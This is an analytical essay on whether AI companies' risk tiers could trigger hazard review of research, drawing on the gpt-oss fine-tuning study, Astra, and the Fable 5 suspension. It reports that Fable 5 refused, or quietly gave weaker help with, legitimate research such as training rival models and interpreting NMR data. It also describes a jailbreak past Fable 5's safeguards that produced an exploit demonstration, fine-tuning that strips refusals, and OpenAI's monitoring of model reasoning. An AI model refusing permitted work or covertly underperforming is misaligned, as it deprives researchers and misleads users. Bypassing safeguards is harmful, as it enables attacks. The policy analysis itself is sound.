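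This check and Google's alert thresholds both need a trained model, so neither could have flagged the gpt-oss study at the proposal stage. They would be more useful as a second check before release. An alert threshold set at o3's level in biology might well have flagged the fine-tuned version, which matched o3 on average across four tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. The check for a change in capability could have missed it if Google relied on general tests, because the training was meant to produce narrow gains and the team expected no dramatic change in general ability. The short dangerous-capability tests would have been more likely to detect it, but Google's framework makes them optional.

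The last substitute is the highest tier a project aims at. The gpt-oss team could have answered "High, in biology and cyber" before training anything, so this would have flagged the study in time. It would also flag every evaluation of whether a finished model has reached High, including many that create nothing dangerous. A laboratory could avoid most of these false alarms by asking whether the project will train a model towards the tier or only test one.

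This still relies on researchers having a dangerous aim and stating it. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for general science or security skills could raise the same capabilities as a by-product. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the new weights, a case that OpenAI's study did not cover. The start-up might never have heard of the High tier, and would describe its project as better software for biologists. To identify such a project, the form would need a question about the capability itself, such as whether the project will make a model much better at planning or correcting laboratory work with viruses. That question would combine a topic trigger with an effect, and it would work without the tier.

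### Models that nobody has placed in a tier

OpenAI's tiers apply only to its own models, and many open-weight models come from developers in other countries. OpenAI tested the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models in biology but did not fine-tune them for the comparison, so their scores underestimate what an attacker could get from them. It did not assign these models a tier, and most biological design tools have no tier either.

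As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which would mean that open models had matched ChatGPT Agent by about July 2026. A university team that wanted to fine-tune one of those models might have had no tier to look up. Thousands of modified models with their safeguards disabled are also in circulation, and testing each would be expensive.

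Independent evaluators publish results that could fill part of the gap. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared them with leading open and closed models. GPT-5.5 scored at or near the top on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge and outscored all the human experts. Britain's AI Security Institute reported success rates for Claude Mythos Preview in simulated cyberattacks. Neither evaluator's results are equivalent to a tier assigned by a company. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from 10 developers, but it measures whether they refuse risky requests and answer harmless ones. Those results are weak evidence about the worst case for an open model, since OpenAI's team was able to train gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing.

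An outside evaluator could not easily turn such scores into OpenAI's tiers, because OpenAI has not published the scores that count as High. A university could use a public score instead, for example by reviewing any project that fine-tunes a model able to beat experts on a named virology test. Anyone could look up the score, whatever country the model came from. But once most good models beat the experts, as GPT-5.5 already does, the rule would cover nearly every project that fine-tunes a good model, so someone would have to keep replacing the test with a harder one.

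### Whether a flag would have helped

The best argument against delaying the gpt-oss paper is that the study was itself a safety measure. Without it, OpenAI would have released the weights knowing much less about what an attacker could do with them. Casper and colleagues argue that without common tests of this kind, developers could overlook dangerous potential or hide it behind superficial safeguards. Publishing the study lets other developers copy its approach and criticise its results.

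The paper also seems to offer attackers little help. People had already made "uncensored" versions of other open models, so it was known that refusals could be removed. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned weights private, and a hazard reviewer could have checked both precautions quickly. The reviewer could also have insisted that OpenAI finish the study before releasing gpt-oss, since delaying the study would have been harmful only if the release went ahead without it.

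The published result is not conclusive. The team acknowledged that its training data were limited and its tools simple, and that more elaborate methods might have elicited more capability from the model. Most of its tests measured performance on harmless tasks related to the dangerous ones. Besides fine-tuning an open model, people can merge it with another model or remove parts of it, and Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows which attacks a developer needs to try.

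The comparison with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes in its conference abstract that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. But the team warned that a series of releases, each adding a little, could together bring open models to High or Critical. Hazard reviewers could miss the same buildup in a series of papers on one dangerous capability, so they would need to track the total uplift.

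## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra: tiers assigned under doubt

OpenAI's gpt-oss team could not look up a tier because nobody had finished testing the model. Even after testing, a company may not know which tier a model belongs in. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. In August 2026 OpenAI treated an unreleased model, Astra, as possibly Critical in cybersecurity for more than three weeks before deciding that it was. A trigger based on either label would have prompted a research review before the company knew whether the label was correct. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra was enough for it to stop some internal research.

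### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the higher standard for any model that had reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained when it launched Opus 4, for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, was much like the current CB-1 threshold on helping beginners with weapons, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

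The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to launch without ASL-3 safeguards. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. Anthropic therefore decided to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted the safeguards in place before they became compulsory and expected to need practice to get them right.

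Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 after more testing. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside it, improved less and stayed at ASL-2. A paper comparing the two new models would have used one model under ASL-3 and one under ASL-2.

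A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Customers would notice no difference, because the same classifiers would check their requests. The difference should matter a great deal to hazard reviewers, but they cannot tell from the ASL-3 label which case applies. A paper on how to defeat Opus 4's safeguards would be dangerous if the model had crossed the threshold, because a beginner could then get serious help with weapons from it. The same paper might matter much less if the model had not crossed it.

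### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic hoped in 2025 that further testing would settle such cases, but by February 2026 it had largely given up on that. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as its example of what it called a zone of ambiguity.

A model enters the zone when it passes most of the biology tests that evaluators can run quickly. Anthropic can then no longer make a convincing case that the risk is low, but it can't make one that the risk is high either, because passing those tests does not show that a beginner with the model could do the laboratory work. Better evidence has to come from slower studies with real experiments. Anthropic supported one extensive laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that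 more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This last difficulty could keep a model in the zone for as long as anyone uses it. To remove the precautionary label, evaluators would have to keep studying an old model while everyone else moved to its successor, which would probably be in the zone too. Nobody might have a good reason to finish that work.

The ambiguity also undermined one purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. It could apply safeguards to its own models when it only suspected they had crossed a threshold, but that suspicion was unlikely to persuade others. Anthropic gave two other reasons for rewriting the policy. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It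 cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, meaning to fill them in later, but it restructured the policy before reaching those levels. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in use, but the February post describes the system of levels mostly as part of the original design. In the public version history, which runs to version 3.3, Anthropic last mentions an ASL in the entry for 14 May 2025, about which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard had to guard against. The entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3 concern thresholds, Risk Reports and oversight.

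A university that wrote "ASL-3 or above" into its review form in 2025 would now have trouble applying it to new models. It could consult Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and discuss a model's capabilities, how someone could misuse them, and the safeguards in place. These reports give a specialist much more information than a label does, but someone has to read and interpret them. A tier trigger was attractive because a person without expertise could apply it in a minute.

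### Astra's path to Critical

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra much faster. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical.

In between, OpenAI gathered fairly direct evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model in the High tier, and also found and used two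 flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both using flaws it had discovered.

Evaluators can find out within hours whether an exploit works, without recruiting beginners to work in a laboratory, as they might for a biology test. This probably explains much of why doubt about Astra lasted 25 days while Anthropic's uncertainty in biology persisted. Cyber labels may therefore deserve more trust than biology labels, even within the same framework.

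While OpenAI was still unsure, it stopped several kinds of work, some of them for other reasons. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task.

| Work that stopped | Reason OpenAI gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring after the Hugging Face incident | The pause lasted two weeks; smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
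| Internal Astra activities that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out Critical capability | By 18 August some training and evaluations met the requirements; many others were still waiting |
| The largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | To set higher safety and security standards for the training environment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | The same standards | Still on hold on 1 September |

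Only the pause of 7 August followed clearly from the tier. The two-week pause had mixed causes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the company later wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. An outsider can't tell how much of this work would have stopped if Astra had been an ordinary High model.

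OpenAI made these decisions itself, but its posts on Astra name no person or committee behind the pause. According to the posts, the safety, security and research teams can stop a single run. Automated monitors watch the models' reasoning and actions, and if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page those teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the run if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

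Astra's possible tier also changed which work OpenAI monitored. Until 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring for RL training and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. From that date, it required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of using a model, so even the research that continued became more expensive.

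This is the best precedent for a tier that governs research before release. It worked partly because one company owned the model and the computers and employed the researchers. A university has no such control over a project, though it could ask for a review. However, the first signs came from tests in early August, so anyone who proposed a project on Astra in July would have had no tier to report.

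### What a doubtful label is worth

People can easily drop the qualification when they repeat a precautionary label. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and the same day Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI did reach that conclusion two weeks later. If the evidence had gone the other way, anyone who copied the label into a review form would have treated a High model as Critical.

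Suppose, for example, that a company assigns a tier whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and it puts the chance at 15, 20, 30, 40 and 95 per cent for five models. All five get the label, but on average only two of them have the ability, because the five chances add up to 2. A reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell the 15 per cent model from the 95 per cent one.

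A low cutoff makes sense for safeguards, because an unnecessary classifier uses some computing power and annoys some customers, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. In a hazard review, a false alarm takes up a specialist's time and may delay useful work, and the company did not have these drawbacks in mind when it chose its cutoff. Still, a trigger only has to justify a closer look, and a suspicion is often enough. The simplest improvement would be for companies to say whether a tier is confirmed or precautionary, as OpenAI did for Astra. Reviewers could then use confirmed tiers for ordinary papers and act on precautionary ones only when a project would be dangerous if the suspicion were right.

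### Tiers that change during a project

A team might propose a study of chemistry tutoring with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, switch to Opus 4 when it is released in May, and submit the paper in September. The team would have reported an ASL-2 model on the form, but most of the paper's results would come from a model behind ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could still move that model back to ASL-2 before the paper is published.

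The review office has to choose when to check a model's tier. If it checks at the proposal, researchers know early whether they need review, but the office will miss every model whose tier rises later, as Astra's did. If it checks at submission, the tier is current, but the review may come too late to change the experiments. Under a third rule, the team would report back when it changes models or when a company raises a model's tier, and any review would cover only the remaining work. OpenAI did something similar when it checked its Astra workloads against the new requirements and let those that met them continue.

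The third rule is the most sensible, but someone has to keep track of tier changes. OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High in cyber in February 2026 and named its first Critical one in September. A three-year doctoral project could go through several such changes while its subject stayed the same, and most students would not think to report them.

### Marking essays with a High model

Since February, OpenAI has released a series of models that it treats as High in cybersecurity. People also use these models to translate interviews, tidy data and mark essays. A trigger that covers every paper using a High model would send a study of whether a chatbot grades school essays fairly to a hazard reviewer, who would have only the essays to examine.

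Suppose, for illustration, that a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 5 are hazardous, and that 600 of the papers use a High model, including 3 of the hazardous ones. The trigger flags those 600 papers, of which 3, or 0.5 per cent, are hazardous. This equals the base rate, so picking 600 papers at random would do as well on average. In the formula for the share of flags that are right, *s* and *f* are both 0.6, so they cancel out and leave only *b*.

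The invented numbers make the failure unusually clear-cut, but its cause is general. A tier trigger helps reviewers identify hazardous papers only if those papers use High models more often than other papers do. That difference shrinks as High models become everyone's usual choice.

The conference could require the tier's domain to match the paper's subject, so that a model rated High in cyber counts only for papers on cyber. This would exclude the essays, but the subject would then mostly decide which papers are reviewed. The tier's only effect would be to exempt cyber papers that use weaker models. That exemption would sometimes be a mistake, since Anthropic's researchers used one such model, Opus 4.6, to find serious flaws in real software.

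### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models by name, regardless of how people were using them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Scientific American also reported. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

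According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not specify the security concern. It was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

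The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back online the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Any study that relied on it would have stopped for the same length of time, whether it was about essay marking or software exploits.

Security researchers worried mostly about the precedent. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent figures warned that the government might weaken the country's defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told the outlet that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He was predicting what companies would dare to build, and the ban ended too soon to test that prediction.

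Many researchers had been angry with Anthropic before the government stepped in. Fable 5 had been refusing to help with tasks such as training rival language models and debugging AI code, or quietly giving weaker help. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the company apologised and made the restrictions visible, but kept them. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling".

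Biologists had similar trouble, which continued after the model came back. In early July the blogger mattsbiodefense (2026) wrote in *Five Things* that Fable 5 would not help with anything remotely related to biology. It had refused to interpret data from NMR spectroscopy, a standard way to determine a molecule's structure.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes a harmful one less likely to get through. It gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. OpenAI warned of similar errors before it began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

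These classifiers are topic triggers that apply to single requests. Many false alarms are acceptable because each one does little harm. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a coding question, for example, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A wrongly flagged paper has no such substitute, so a conference that flagged papers as broadly as the companies flag requests would cause far more disruption.

### Access without the safeguards

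A hazard reviewer needs to ask what the research team could get the model to do, rather than which tier it is in. The tier describes the underlying model, which is the same in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra raises the same problem, because OpenAI's published exploit results come from a version with the wider cyber access that OpenAI plans to give defenders, while ordinary customers get a more restricted version.

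A narrower trigger would flag a project if the team has a high-tier model without its usual safeguards. In the invented conference above, perhaps 10 papers would come from such teams, including 2 of the 5 hazardous ones. One in five flags would be correct, compared with one in 200 for the broad trigger, but reviewers would miss 3 hazardous papers instead of 2.

Several groups have access of this kind:

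- the partners that use Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's strict safeguards in biology as well as cyber, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*;
- the testers to whom OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and the defenders due to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue;
- organisations that Anthropic has exempted from some of its ASL-3 classifiers; and
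- the companies' own staff, and some of the government and private evaluators who test models for them.

In 2025, Anthropic described the conditions for its exemptions. An organisation needed an existing relationship with the company, proof that it was legitimate, basic security measures and a record of following the usage policy. Anthropic would keep monitoring the organisation and could switch the classifiers back on. The conditions don't cover what the organisation may publish.

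Other agreements do cover publication. METR's agreement for the gpt-oss review gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, but did not require anyone to judge whether the text was dangerous.

An application for special access would be a good place to add a hazard question. The company is already reviewing the team, the work has not begun, and the team has to explain why the normal safeguards interfere with its work. The company could ask what the team expects to publish and send the few worrying answers to an outside specialist. The question should refer to restricted access instead of a tier, because Anthropic has no cyber tier, so a rule that required one would not cover Mythos 5.

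The trigger would have some large gaps. Nobody has to apply for access to an open model whose safeguards someone has already removed, so the form would also have to ask whether the team will use such a model or remove the safeguards itself. The Amazon researchers had no special access to Fable 5 when they got past its safeguards, so the form would need to ask about attempts to defeat safeguards too. That question would flag most research on jailbreaks, much of which is done to make models safer. But jailbreak research is a much smaller field than cyber, and the question of what to print comes up in nearly all of its papers.

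Some researchers think too few people have this access. Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have created a programme to give academics and people at non-profits access without the safeguards. If companies did that, the trigger would flag more papers, and most of the additional ones would probably be harmless. The change might still be worthwhile, because a company that now refuses an unknown biologist for fear of what she might publish could agree if someone else would read the paper first. Companies currently require an existing relationship, which favours large organisations, so a trigger based on access would mostly flag work by teams they already trust.

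The company should not do the hazard review itself. Amazon's finding embarrassed Anthropic and led to the shutdown of its newest models. A company in that position has a strong incentive to call a paper too dangerous to publish, as Google's treatment of critical papers suggests.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and an outside reviewer could use much of it. The draft has four criteria:

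1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
3. how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack; and
4. how easily someone could find out about it.

The first criterion is uplift, which the Chinese and Google topic lists left out. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on it, because other models could do the same work. The fourth criterion needs adjusting for research papers, because a technique that only one team knows scores low until the team publishes it. A reviewer has to score it as if the paper were already out. For the Amazon report, the reviewer might have let the team announce that a bypass existed but asked it to hold back the prompts until Anthropic had the new classifier running, which took less than three weeks.
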